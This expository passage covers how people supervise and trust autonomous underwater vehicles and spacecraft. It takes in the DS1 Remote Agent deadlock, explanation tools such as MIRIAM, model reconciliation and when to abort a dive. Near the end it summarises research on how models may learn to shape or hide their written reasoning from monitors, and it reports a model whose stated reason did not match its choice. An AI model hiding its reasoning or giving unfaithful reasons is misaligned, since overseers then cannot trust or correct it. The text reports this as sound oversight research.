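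The DS1 spacecraft was 122 million kilometres away, but its team had far more data than a Sentry watchstander. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) gives the spacecraft's link to Earth as about 4,000 bits a second. Sentry's 64-byte message every minute averages fewer than 9 bits a second.

The planner first surprised the team on Monday 17 May, soon after the experiment began, by searching for a plan in a different way from the one they had seen in ground tests. The team could see no reason for the difference, because conditions on the spacecraft seemed practically identical to those in the tests. They later found that the spacecraft's file of asteroids to photograph was not the same as the copy on the ground. The planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem, but the team could not explain its decision until they compared the inputs.

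The team had also arranged some simulated failures. When Remote Agent tried to turn off a camera, false readings made the switch appear stuck. It tried several more times, then made a new plan that left the camera on. Trade journalist John McHale reported a comparison of this kind of diagnosis to reading a warning light, which may indicate a problem with the engine or with the light's sensor. Remote Agent correctly told the two apart in every simulated failure before it faced a real one, but its builders had chosen the simulated failures in advance.

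At about seven on Tuesday morning, Pacific time, the team realised that Remote Agent had not sent the command to stop the ion engine. The plan seemed to be stuck, although the rest of the program was running and the spacecraft was healthy. These signs did not fit a crash of the whole program, or a broken engine, since the command to stop it had never been sent.

Because the spacecraft was safe, the operators did not have to act at once. Rayman (1999) writes in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* that they first sent commands to learn more about the state of the program, before doing anything that might change it, and that some of the results gave them clues. Restarting the program might have got it running again, but would have erased the state they were examining. A signal took more than 13.5 minutes to travel to the spacecraft and back, so they could ask at most four questions an hour if each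 depended on the last answer.

The team ended the experiment late that afternoon. Nayak and colleagues report that the team had found the cause by then. The ion engine shut down through a backup command that Remote Agent had issued when it turned the engine on.

The cause was a timing error between two threads, parts of a program that take turns using the processor. Each thread sometimes had to wait for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how both could end up waiting forever:

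1. The first thread checks whether a new signal has arrived. None has, so it prepares to go to sleep until one does.
2. Before it does so, the processor switches to the second thread, which sends the signal and then waits for a reply.
3. The processor switches back to the first thread, which goes to sleep without checking again.
4. The first thread has missed the signal and the second will never get its reply.

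Programmers call this a deadlock. The designers could have prevented it by stopping the processor from switching threads between the check and the sleep. It was a fault, because they had included the check so that the thread would not miss a signal. But it depended on such unlikely timing that it had never occurred in thousands of chances on the ground, or in more than 300 hours of system testing.

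A separate group at NASA's Ames Research Center then tried to find the error, knowing only that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. They received the executive's source code on Friday, picked out about 700 suspicious-looking lines and made a small model of the relevant part. By Sunday morning, a model checker, a program that tries every order in which threads can take turns, had found the deadlock.

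In 1997 the group had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. Some of them recognised the pattern, which helped them decide where to look. The 1997 check could not have caught this error, because the developers wrote the faulty code afterwards.

Remote Agent's team had meanwhile written a correction, but the project's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock very unlikely to happen again in a short run, and on Friday 21 May they let the uncorrected program attempt its remaining tests over six hours.

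The third surprise came during the ion engine's start-up. Some supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent stopped the start-up sequence. Nayak and colleagues call this the correct response to a missing confirmation. However, Remote Agent's information about the engine no longer matched its real state. By the definitions used here, Remote Agent had made a mistaken decision because of a problem elsewhere in the software. The mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent completed its tests. A week later, the team was still investigating why the confirmation had gone missing.

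## What a vehicle's explanations can show

Supervisors can also ask the vehicle for a reason. Scientists tried this with Sentry in September 2009, on a cruise off Santa Barbara, California. The vehicle was looking for cold seeps, where oil, gas and other hydrocarbons leak from the seafloor. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) describes the trial in *A Robot Starts to Make Decisions on its Own*. Sentry carried a mass spectrometer, which identifies small amounts of chemicals in the water. Sentry's software interpreted the measurements during the dive and could change the planned course.

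When the software detected a likely seep, Sentry reported whether the chemicals seemed to come from microbes or from heat and pressure beneath the seafloor. It could also request a return visit. Rich Camilli, who developed the spectrometer, recalls that the scientists could reply, "Why do you think that?" Sentry then sent some of the data it had processed, and the scientists could approve a closer look. If nobody answered, it carried on with its original tasks.

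Sentry made more than 1,000 chemical measurements on a single mission, but the acoustic link carried only a few characters a minute, so Sentry's answers could include very little of this data. The scientists could still use the answers because they knew the chemistry and needed to see the evidence for a seep, but not every step the program had taken to find it.

While hovering over one target, Sentry took photographs that confirmed recent activity. The cruise's chief scientist had found a seep at that site in 2007 from a crewed submersible, so the scientists had independent evidence that the vehicle was right. But a success at a known site doesn't show how often the vehicle would be right at a new one, and WHOI gives no figures for wrong or rejected reports.

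Whether data count as an explanation depends on who receives them. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019) includes a definition from a working group at a 2019 seminar, under which information in a given form explains something to a group of people if a typical member who takes it in comes to understand that thing. The group's example is a satellite navigation system that takes a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction. The log of traffic messages would explain the detour to an engineer, but most drivers would need a symbol for an accident on the map. Similarly, Sentry's data might explain a suspected seep to a geochemist but not to the watchstander.

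### An expert's account as a decision tree

An explanation can also come from a separate program on the ship. One example is MIRIAM, a chat program for supervisors of underwater vehicles. Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh developed it with the company SeeByte. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers built MIRIAM's explanations. An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers then turned this account into a decision tree that connects each behaviour with its possible reasons.

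When a supervisor asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission's current status and history. It may find two possible reasons, a GPS fix or a move to the vehicle's safe depth of 5 metres, and give both with medium confidence. If the supervisor asks again after more data has arrived, the answer may be a GPS fix with high confidence. "High" means a probability above 80 percent, "medium" 40 to 80 percent and "low" below 40 percent. The supervisor can also ask why the vehicle is not doing something, and may learn, for example, that it cannot make GPS fixes on its way to the next point.

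This method works with any planner, even a neural network, because the expert only has to interpret the vehicle's behaviour. It also gives supervisors reasons in terms that another operator would use. However, the tree contains the expert's understanding of the vehicle rather than the vehicle's own program. If the expert has misunderstood a rule, every supervisor receives the same wrong reason. A software update can also make the tree outdated. If the tree lists only normal reasons for a spiral, MIRIAM will give one of them even when the real cause is a jammed fin.

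In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested different styles of explanation on 21 people who worked on software for underwater vehicles. Three groups of seven watched the same three videos of missions, in which an operator questioned MIRIAM, but MIRIAM's answers contained several brief reasons for one group, several detailed reasons for another and a single detailed reason for the third. After each video, the participants rated statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

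| Style of explanation | Helped me understand what the vehicles were doing | Helped me understand how the vehicles work | Worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 6.14 | 5.57 | 6.24 |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.57 | 5.05 | 5.76 |
| One detailed reason | 5.19 | 4.81 | 5.62 |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored significantly higher than the other styles on both measures of understanding, but not on whether they were worth reading. The researchers suggest that experts already knew the details and may have found them distracting. In the second video, the most likely reason changed as new data arrived. This change most affected the group that saw only one reason, perhaps because MIRIAM's explanations seemed inconsistent. When a supervisor has little data, a list of possible causes also conveys the uncertainty more honestly than a single guess.

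The study provides less evidence about how much the explanations helped. Participants rated their own understanding of the vehicle, but nobody tested whether that understanding was correct, and no group watched the videos without explanations. Before the videos, participants rated their knowledge of underwater vehicles at more than 6 out of 7, but those ratings can't serve as a baseline because the question was different. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie, 2020) later reported that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models, meaning their understanding of what the vehicles did and how they worked. That claim also rests on the participants' ratings of their own understanding.

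### A decision tree that imitates the vehicle

Software can build a decision tree without an expert's commentary. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) recorded a simulated vehicle's states and behaviours and trained a tree to predict the behaviours from the states. The tree is a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for a more complicated program. Each branch tests a condition, such as whether the vehicle has found an obstacle, and each endpoint is a behaviour. The explanation software follows the branches that match the vehicle's current data, then turns their conditions into a sentence explaining the behaviour.

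*A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2023) describes a decision tree trained on 5,056 snapshots from ten simulated missions. The tree used five inputs, including the vehicle's current objective and the type of progress it was making, to predict which of six behaviours applied, such as surveying, holding position or avoiding an obstacle. It was right about 90 percent of the time. A neural network did no better, so the researchers kept the tree, whose rules people can read.

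The tree's accuracy rose to 99 percent in a trial with two surface vessels on the Charles River in Boston. But the trial was easier in at least one respect, because the vessels never had to hold position, a behaviour the tree had sometimes confused with others in simulation. During one mission, a vessel had already started its survey when the tree predicted a different behaviour, so the program gave a false explanation. Gavriilidis and colleagues suspect that the tree made errors because it lacked data on some internal state of the vehicle.

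A tree can also predict the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Suppose a vehicle turns into the current whenever turbidity passes a threshold, and on every training mission the water was also warmer at those moments. A tree that tested temperature instead would predict every turn correctly but give the wrong reason for it. The supervisors might not notice until the vehicle met a cloud of cold mud and turned when the tree predicted it would keep going.

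Because the tree can run on the ship, the vehicle only needs to send the tree's inputs. If each of the five inputs had at most eight possible values, they would fit into two bytes. This approach suits a vehicle that switches among a few behaviours, but a tree with five inputs could hardly imitate a planner such as PLUMES.

### Answers to different questions

The 2023 framework had no formal user study, but a related project tested explanations on 21 people from robotics companies and universities (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*). The participants watched videos of simulated missions with three kinds of explanation. Causal explanations gave the reason for the vehicle's current behaviour, counterfactual ones answered "what if" questions, and contrastive ones answered "why not" questions. At set points in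 the videos, the participants answered three-option questions about the mission.

| Type of question | Causal | Counterfactual | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the vehicle made a decision | 100% | 55% | 76% |
| Where things were | 47% | 77% | 78% |
| The vehicle's internal state | 68% | 56% | 36% |
| All questions | 76% | 60% | 70% |

These percentages measure correct answers, so they are better evidence of understanding than the MIRIAM ratings. The results suggest that supervisors need different explanations for different purposes. A reason for the current behaviour helped participants most with questions about that reason, but fewer than half of their answers about the vehicle's surroundings were correct.

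The researchers compared the results with the 33 percent that people would get by guessing. Someone who watched the videos without explanations would probably also do better than guessing, so the study can't show how much the explanations added. The researchers also didn't test whether participants could recognise a wrong explanation.

Explanations also take effort to read. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) studied contrastive explanations for people supervising a ship's automatic collision avoidance. Participants generally found it useful to compare the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, but their answers also indicated a higher workload. One participant thought that such explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were nearby.

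### Understood, faithful and true

A supervisor may understand an explanation that doesn't match the calculation behind the vehicle's decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches that calculation. A faithful explanation can still be false about the sea, because the vehicle may have used a wrong world model.

The southwest turn shows the difference. Suppose the vehicle reports in a short message that it detected a chemical signal and that its probability of a vent in the southwest rose from 0.3 to 0.63. The watchstander understands the message, and it faithfully describes the calculation that caused the turn. But if the signal is equally likely from either vent, as in the earlier case of the mistaken turn, the probability should have stayed at 0.3.

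In every row of the table below, the planner turns because of the chemical signal. In the last row, a surrogate tree on the ship has wrongly learned to attribute such turns to temperature.

| Explanation the watchstander receives | Conditions at sea | Faithful? | True about the sea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical signal makes a vent southwest more likely | The signal is four times as likely from the southwest vent | Yes | Yes |
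| A chemical signal makes a vent southwest more likely | The signal is equally likely from either vent | Yes | No |
| The water is warmer to the southwest | The water is warmer to the southwest | No | Yes |

Even a more careful watchstander could not tell the first two rows apart, because the messages are identical. The vehicle could make the error easier to find by also sending the two probabilities it assumed for the signal, one for each vent. A scientist who knew about the currents could then dispute those numbers and recalculate the belief. Rounded to the nearest percent, both probabilities fit into two bytes.

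Sentry's answers in 2009 had a similar advantage because the scientists received data they could interpret themselves. A sentence such as "there is probably a seep here" would have been shorter but given them nothing to check.

A full log of the planner's inputs, probabilities and scores would usually be the most faithful explanation, but few supervisors could read it during a dive. A short message has to leave out most of the log. For the southwest turn, the signal and the two assumed probabilities matter most, because changing any of them could reverse the decision.

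### When the supervisor's model is wrong

The best-developed theory of robot explanations treats them as corrections to a person's model of the robot. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call this process model reconciliation. Let *M*ᴿ be the robot's model of its task, and *M*ᴴ the person's version of that model. *C*(*π*, *M*) is the cost of a plan *π* according to model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when

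*C*(*π*, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ), but *C*(*π*, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ)

The robot's plan is the best one in its own model, but a different plan is better in the person's model, *M*ᴴ. An explanation is a set of changes to *M*ᴴ that brings the robot's plan closer to being the best there too, and a complete explanation makes it the best.

The paper's example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. A single command does both. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot pick up a block, tuck in its arm and drive away, and thinks the tuck was a waste of time. The person's model lacks three facts that the robot's model includes: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To explain the plan, the robot only has to supply the first fact, because the optimal plan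 in the person's model then includes the tuck.

But learning another true fact can invalidate this short explanation. If the person next learns that the torso must also be low, but not that tucking lowers it, the robot's plan will seem to be missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if correcting the remaining differences between the models cannot invalidate it. A monotonic explanation may have to be longer, and so take longer to send over a slow acoustic link.

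If the supervisor expected the vehicle to keep going north because the chemical reading never reached the ship, the shortest complete explanation for the turn is the reading. If the supervisor had the reading but thought both vents were equally likely to produce that signal, the vehicle would instead have to send the probability it had assigned to the signal for each vent.

To choose the shortest explanation, the vehicle needs a model of what the supervisor already believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume it has one, although they acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn it. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) replaces this assumption with a dialogue in which the robot offers an explanation and learns about the supervisor's beliefs from the response.

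Supervisors and planners may also lack a common vocabulary. A planner might work with coordinates and times, while an operator thinks about the far side of a ridge. *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* presents a method for underwater missions that automatically adds such concepts of space and time to the planner's model, so that explanations can refer to them.

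### When the vehicle's model is wrong

Suppose the supervisor is a scientist who has measured the current and knows that the signal could equally well have come from either vent. Her probability of 0.3 for the southwest is correct. The vehicle's explanation is that the signal is four times as likely from a southwest vent. If she accepts this, her model will agree with the vehicle's and the turn will look sensible to her. The explanation then succeeds by the standard of model reconciliation, even though she has replaced a true belief with a false one.

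The standard allows this because it compares the two models with each other, not with the sea. In the 2017 method, every change to the person's model has to agree with the robot's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) likewise defines an explanation as an update that makes the robot's best plan the best in the person's model too. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) states the underlying assumption that the robot treats its own model as correct, since it would already have changed a model it knew to be wrong. The paper notes that an explanation may become an error report if someone discovers that the robot's model is incorrect. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person could respond by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but they don't develop a method for this.

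In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) allow either the user's or the robot's understanding to be corrected. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model searches the robot's records for the reason. It checks whether the records include that kind of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has detected the object in the room, and whether a condition for the action is missing.

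For example, the robot may refuse to open a drawer because its world model lists the drawer as already open. If the user replies that the drawer is closed, the software changes the entry. If the robot hasn't detected a cup that the user can see, the software may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view, or add the cup to the world model. Users can correct facts about the current scene this way, but they can't teach the robot a new skill or a new kind of object.

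A similar system could let Sentry's supervisors correct the speed of the current in its plume model, but not add a current that the model lacks. Checking the vehicle's information is also harder for them than for the wheelchair user, who can look at the drawer. If they overrule the vehicle without independent evidence, they may make a good estimate worse. The vehicle could reduce this risk by keeping both its estimate and theirs, and reporting whether the two lead to different courses. If both lead southwest, nobody has to settle the disagreement before the turn.

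### Explanations from language models

Language models can make explanations easier to read, but fluent text may make a wrong reason harder to notice. Gavriilidis and colleagues trained three small language models to describe simulated marine vehicles. The best model scored about 98 percent on a measure of whether details such as speed, heading and behaviour matched the vehicle's data. A sentence could score perfectly on this measure and still give the wrong reason for a turn.

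The participants in their study chose between explanations written by a language model and explanations from templates by human experts, without knowing the source of each. They preferred the templates in 70 percent of cases and the language model in 15 percent, and otherwise chose all or none. But each choice included two templates and only one text from the language model, so someone picking one at random would have chosen a template two-thirds of the time. When participants picked a single kind, they chose templates about 82 percent of the time, so the preference was real but weaker than it first appears.

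One way to limit errors is to let the language model choose only the words. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) takes the content from an ontology, a structured set of facts and concepts about the robot's world, and uses a language model to turn it into natural sentences. This can keep the explanation consistent with the robot's records, but if those records include a false altitude or omit a current, the explanation will too. The paper leaves the effect on users' trust to future experiments.

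If a language model chose the vehicle's course, supervisors might treat its written reasoning as the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a language model's explanation of its answer helped other models predict what it would do in slightly different cases. The explanations helped for every model tested, so they contained information about how the models made decisions. But some were badly misleading. In one moral dilemma about a vehicle and pedestrians, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

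Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what the written reasoning contains. Better initial training and some architectural changes made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could make them better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

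Engineers can program a planner such as PLUMES to log the probabilities and scores that determined its choice. A language model's written reasoning is not such a record, so engineers would have to test whether it gives the real reasons for a choice. They could run the model many times on the same mission data, with and without the chemical signal. If the model turned southwest just as often without the signal, the signal was probably not the reason for the turn, even if the model had written that it was.

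## Trust, monitoring and the decision to intervene

A supervisor who has studied the telemetry and read the vehicle's explanation may still not know why it turned southwest. The supervisor must then decide whether to intervene while the vehicle keeps swimming, and that decision depends partly on how much they trust it.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behaviour, such as letting the vehicle continue a detour, and from trustworthiness, which is how capable the vehicle actually is. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) adds that trustworthiness also depends on how much authority the vehicle has and what its actions could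 lead to. A vehicle may be trustworthy enough to choose between two survey lines in open water but not to choose a route under an ice shelf.

People sometimes rely on machines they don't trust, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this is likely when people have a very high workload. A watchstander may also trust a vehicle but call it back because the captain needs the ship elsewhere. Counting interventions is therefore a poor way to measure trust. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) describes an experiment that recorded interventions and trust separately. Participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching for survivors. They could intervene by changing how widely the robots spread out, and they reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

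Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's trustworthiness. Too much trust can lead people to rely on a machine where they shouldn't. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Too little trust can lead people to reject a capable machine, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. On an expedition, a supervisor who trusts a vehicle too much may leave it running when it is broken, and one who trusts it too little may call it back just before it finds a vent.

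Supervisors need to match their trust to the vehicle's reliability at each task and moment, not just on average. Sentry's position estimate is poor in the middle of the water column and good near the seabed, once the watchstander has corrected it. A watchstander who kept an average level of trust throughout the dive would trust the estimate too much on the way down and too little during the survey. Lee and See call trust specific when it follows such differences between a machine's functions and over time.

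Trust in a machine can rest on how well it has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these is more fragile. For an exploring vehicle, past performance is often the weakest of the three.

### Why exploration makes calibration difficult

Suppose an adaptive vehicle makes a seriously mistaken decision on one dive in ten, at random. The expedition that tested PHORTEX in the Guaymas Basin had four dives. This vehicle would have a 66 percent chance of completing four dives without such a mistake, so its supervisors would learn little from a perfect expedition. That chance would fall below 5 percent only with 29 dives.

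Sentry has made more than 800 dives, but nearly all of them followed scripts, so its record is mainly evidence of how well it carries out a plan rather than how well it would choose one.

A vehicle's long record of good choices may also not predict how well it will choose at a new site. A vehicle that has always found vents in weak currents may choose badly in strong ones. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers testing spacecraft on Earth can't fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space. Testing in orbit is expensive, and a mistake there can have serious consequences.

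Supervisors may never learn which choice was right. If they let the vehicle go southwest and it finds nothing, there may be no vent there, or the vehicle may have missed one. If they call it back, they don't learn what it would have found. A crew that overrules every odd turn therefore never gets the evidence that could show its distrust is wrong.

Hobbs and colleagues report that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then lose trust quickly after an error. With underwater vehicles, people may instead start with low trust. Ho, Pavlovic and colleagues (2011), in *Human Factors Issues When Operating Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, a Canadian defence report, write that operators commonly have little trust that a vehicle will complete its mission, because data on its position and health are missing, late or inaccurate. They acknowledge that few experiments have measured how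 large such problems are. Low trust may be quite well calibrated when nobody can check whether the vehicle is doing its task.

### When to abort

A supervisor who suspects a fault can weigh the loss from a needless abort against the loss from doing nothing. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *C* the loss from a needless abort (mostly ship time and survey data), and *L* the expected loss that an abort would prevent if there is a fault.

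Aborting wastes *C* if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Leaving the vehicle alone has an expected cost of *pL*. Aborting is the cheaper choice when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a needless abort costs $50,000 and leaving a fault alone costs $250,000 on average. The supervisor should abort if the probability of a fault is above 50,000/300,000, or about 0.17. If leaving a fault alone costs $2.5 million on average, the threshold falls to about 0.02.

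In the earlier example of an unplanned turn, the probability of a fault was 0.11 given normal actuator data and a measurement of the current. On that evidence, the supervisor should let the vehicle continue if the smaller loss applies, but abort if the larger one does.

A supervisor who aborts whenever the probability that something is wrong is just above 0.02 will find nothing wrong about 49 times in 50. A supervisor with perfectly calibrated trust would do the same, though the crew might mistake these aborts for distrust of the vehicle.

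The expected loss *L* must exclude any loss that an abort would not prevent. In open water, Sentry can drop its weights and float to the surface. A vehicle that did this under an ice shelf would float up against the ice, so a useful abort would have to bring it back to open water first.

A mistaken decision usually wastes time rather than endangering the vehicle, and the supervisor may be able to correct it with a new course. The same formula applies, but *p* is now the probability that the decision is mistaken, *C* is the value of what a sound decision would have found, and *L* is the value of the survey time that a mistaken one would waste. If *C* is $40,000 and *L* is $20,000, the supervisor should overrule the vehicle only when *p* is above 0.67. In the earlier example *p* reached 0.51, which is too low to justify overruling the vehicle.

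### When to ask first

The supervisor can often request more data before deciding. This is worthwhile if the data could change the decision and the benefit would outweigh the harm from the delay.

At the start of the same example, the probability of a fault was 0.2. This is above the threshold of 0.17, so the supervisor should abort if no more data is available, at an expected cost of 0.8 × $50,000, or $40,000. But the supervisor could first request the state of the actuators, which has a 0.9 probability of being normal if there is no fault and a 0.3 probability if there is one.

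A normal result would lower the probability of a fault to 0.08, and the supervisor would leave the vehicle alone. Faults missed this way have an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.3 × $250,000, or $15,000. After an abnormal result, the supervisor would abort, and needless aborts have an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.1 × $50,000, or $4,000. The total is $19,000, so the query saves $21,000 on average, before counting the cost of the delay.

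If the expected loss from a fault, $50,000 (0.2 × $250,000), built up evenly over ten hours, waiting one minute for the answer would cost about $83. If the vehicle were diving towards the seabed and might hit it within that minute, waiting could cost the full $50,000, and the supervisor should abort at once. Remote Agent's operators could wait more than 13 minutes for each answer because their spacecraft was safe.

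With an expected loss of $2.5 million, the query would be useless even if the answer came immediately. A normal result would still leave the probability of a fault at 0.08, above the threshold of 0.02, so the supervisor would abort either way.

### How likely a fault is to cost the vehicle

Ship time has a known price, but the expected loss from a fault is much harder to estimate because few teams have lost enough vehicles to calculate it from their own records. In *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008) instead asked experts to estimate the probability of losing Autosub3, a British vehicle that was about to work under Antarctic ice.

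Ten experts considered 63 faults that had occurred on 28 missions of an autonomous underwater vehicle. For each fault, eight of the experts directly estimated the probability of losing the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. They also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5, and the researchers weighted the estimates by these ratings when averaging them.

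In one of these faults, the vehicle failed to home in on a signal and "headed off in an uncontrolled direction." The last column of the table shows what the abort threshold would be if the vehicle were worth $5 million and a needless abort cost $50,000. Both figures are invented.

| Environment | Lowest and highest estimates | Weighted average | Abort threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.021 | 0.32 |
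| Coast | 0.001 to 0.2 | 0.052 | 0.16 |
| Sea ice | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.147 | 0.06 |
| Ice shelf | 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.478 | 0.02 |

For the same fault, the supervisor should tolerate much more doubt in open water than under an ice shelf. The thresholds may still be too high. The experts read that operators had stopped the mission with an acoustic command, so they may have estimated the danger that remained after this intervention. The fault would probably be more dangerous without it.

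The experts disagreed even more about a navigation fault that sent the vehicle on the wrong heading. One estimated the probability of loss in open water at 0.005 and another at 0.8. With the same invented costs, the abort threshold would be 0.67 for the first expert and 0.01 for the second.

Much of this disagreement came from different assumptions. The expert who answered 0.8 assumed that the fault occurred 15 kilometres into the mission and that the systems for tracking or aborting it had also failed, while several others assumed that these systems still worked. Brito and colleagues recommended asking the expert to reconsider with that assumption stated. A supervisor would at least know whether the ship was still receiving the vehicle's signals, and should use a higher expected loss if it wasn't.

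The estimates also depend on how the experts' answers are averaged. A logarithmic average lowers the ice-shelf figure in the table from 0.48 to 0.24. But it is zero if even one expert answers zero, which happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water. The researchers therefore used the ordinary weighted average, which gives higher estimates.

They combined the estimates with the distances at which faults had occurred to predict the risk of losing Autosub3 during a whole expedition to Pine Island Glacier, planned for early 2009. The predicted risk ranged from 10 percent for the minimum set of missions without sea ice to 23 percent for the full set with 30 kilometres of sea ice. The person responsible for the vehicle accepted these risks. Both autonomous vehicles that had previously gone under ice shelves had failed to return.

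These figures assumed that before each mission the team would run Autosub3 for 28 to 48 kilometres in a place where they could recover it. Faults tend to appear early, so this run could reveal them before the mission began. It would also give supervisors some recent evidence of the vehicle's condition before it went beyond their reach.

### How people decide to step in

Supervisors rarely calculate a threshold during a dive, and experience affects when they act. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring unknown tunnels. Participants watched a map, camera images and status messages, and could intervene once in each of four runs by giving the robot a new waypoint. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so the researchers could compare their timing.

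The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. The novices reacted to clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling, coming close to an obstacle or returning to explored ground. Participants who knew more about robots gave the robot longer to solve the problem itself.

Such signs can mislead a supervisor. A vehicle using PLUMES may go back over the same water for hours because it has found the strongest part of a plume. The study can't show whether the experienced participants would have recognised this, because the researchers built a failure into every run. A participant who always waited for the robot to get stuck would have done well. The participants also had live images, which Sentry's watchstanders don't have.

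*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a trial in which five participants took over from a real autonomous vessel in a sheltered Norwegian harbour. The researchers examined the participants' awareness of the situation, workload and trust. A trial of this size can reveal problems with a control screen, but it can't establish how well people's trust matches the vessel's ability. The participants also had a 5G connection, which would not reach a vehicle 4,000 metres underwater.

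The three-day, six-participant study of the proposed Neptune probe also examined trust when supervisors can't intervene in time. Castano and colleagues injected the camera reset partly to test whether operators trusted the probe after it behaved unexpectedly.

Before the reset, while the participants were still planning, a scientist agreed to add an observation that the probe would make only if its software detected a plume. This reduced the predicted chance of the scientist's original observation from nearly 100 percent to 70 percent. The scientist felt that the change had compromised that observation, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan without using autonomy.

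This may not have been distrust. The scientist would have given up a nearly certain result for a gamble, and might have objected even if the software were perfect. Castano and colleagues report how participants used the tools and negotiated priorities, but not whether their trust rose or fell after the reset. The study covered only one cycle of planning and results, which was not enough for anyone to adjust their trust to the probe's record. The researchers planned further studies with several cycles and more complicated missions.

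### When people have not settled what they want

Supervisors can judge whether a vehicle made a good choice only if they know what they wanted it to achieve. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, spent about ten hours interviewing ten operators of the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance to learn how a team might communicate its intentions to a more autonomous rover.

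The interviews showed that these intentions form gradually. Scientists propose observations, engineers work out what the rover's power and time allow, and both groups revise the plan through many conversations. Some people spend much of their time explaining one group's reasons to the other. The missions created some of these coordinating roles only months after operations began, when the need became clear.

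Much of this reasoning never reaches the rover. Its team sends an exact plan of activities, and under normal conditions the rover departs from it only slightly. An autonomous rover would have to choose between activities itself. If the scientists wanted a picture of a particular rock to help them choose the next day's route, a planner given only the picture's priority might replace it with a picture of a better-looking rock. The team might then lose trust in the software, even though it had done exactly what they asked.

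Chan and colleagues found it difficult to get operators to state their planning intentions, and expect this to get harder as rovers make more decisions. Their evidence is about how people work together on rovers that mostly follow plans, so it doesn't show how much those people would trust a rover that made its own decisions.

### Giving meaning to the data

Jeffrey Kaeli, an engineer at Woods Hole, makes a similar argument about underwater vehicles in *Do AUVs Dream of Electric Eels?* (2017). A vehicle's software can sort seabed images into groups, but it doesn't label one group "rocky" and another "sandy" as a person would. Kaeli argues that operators can trust a vehicle more as they convey to it more of what the groups mean to people. Trust and shared meaning then reinforce each other, but the slow acoustic link limits both.

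Kaeli's remedy is for the vehicle to send the few images that best represent everything it has photographed so far, which a person on the ship then labels. After that, the vehicle only needs to report which group each new image belongs to and where it took the image.

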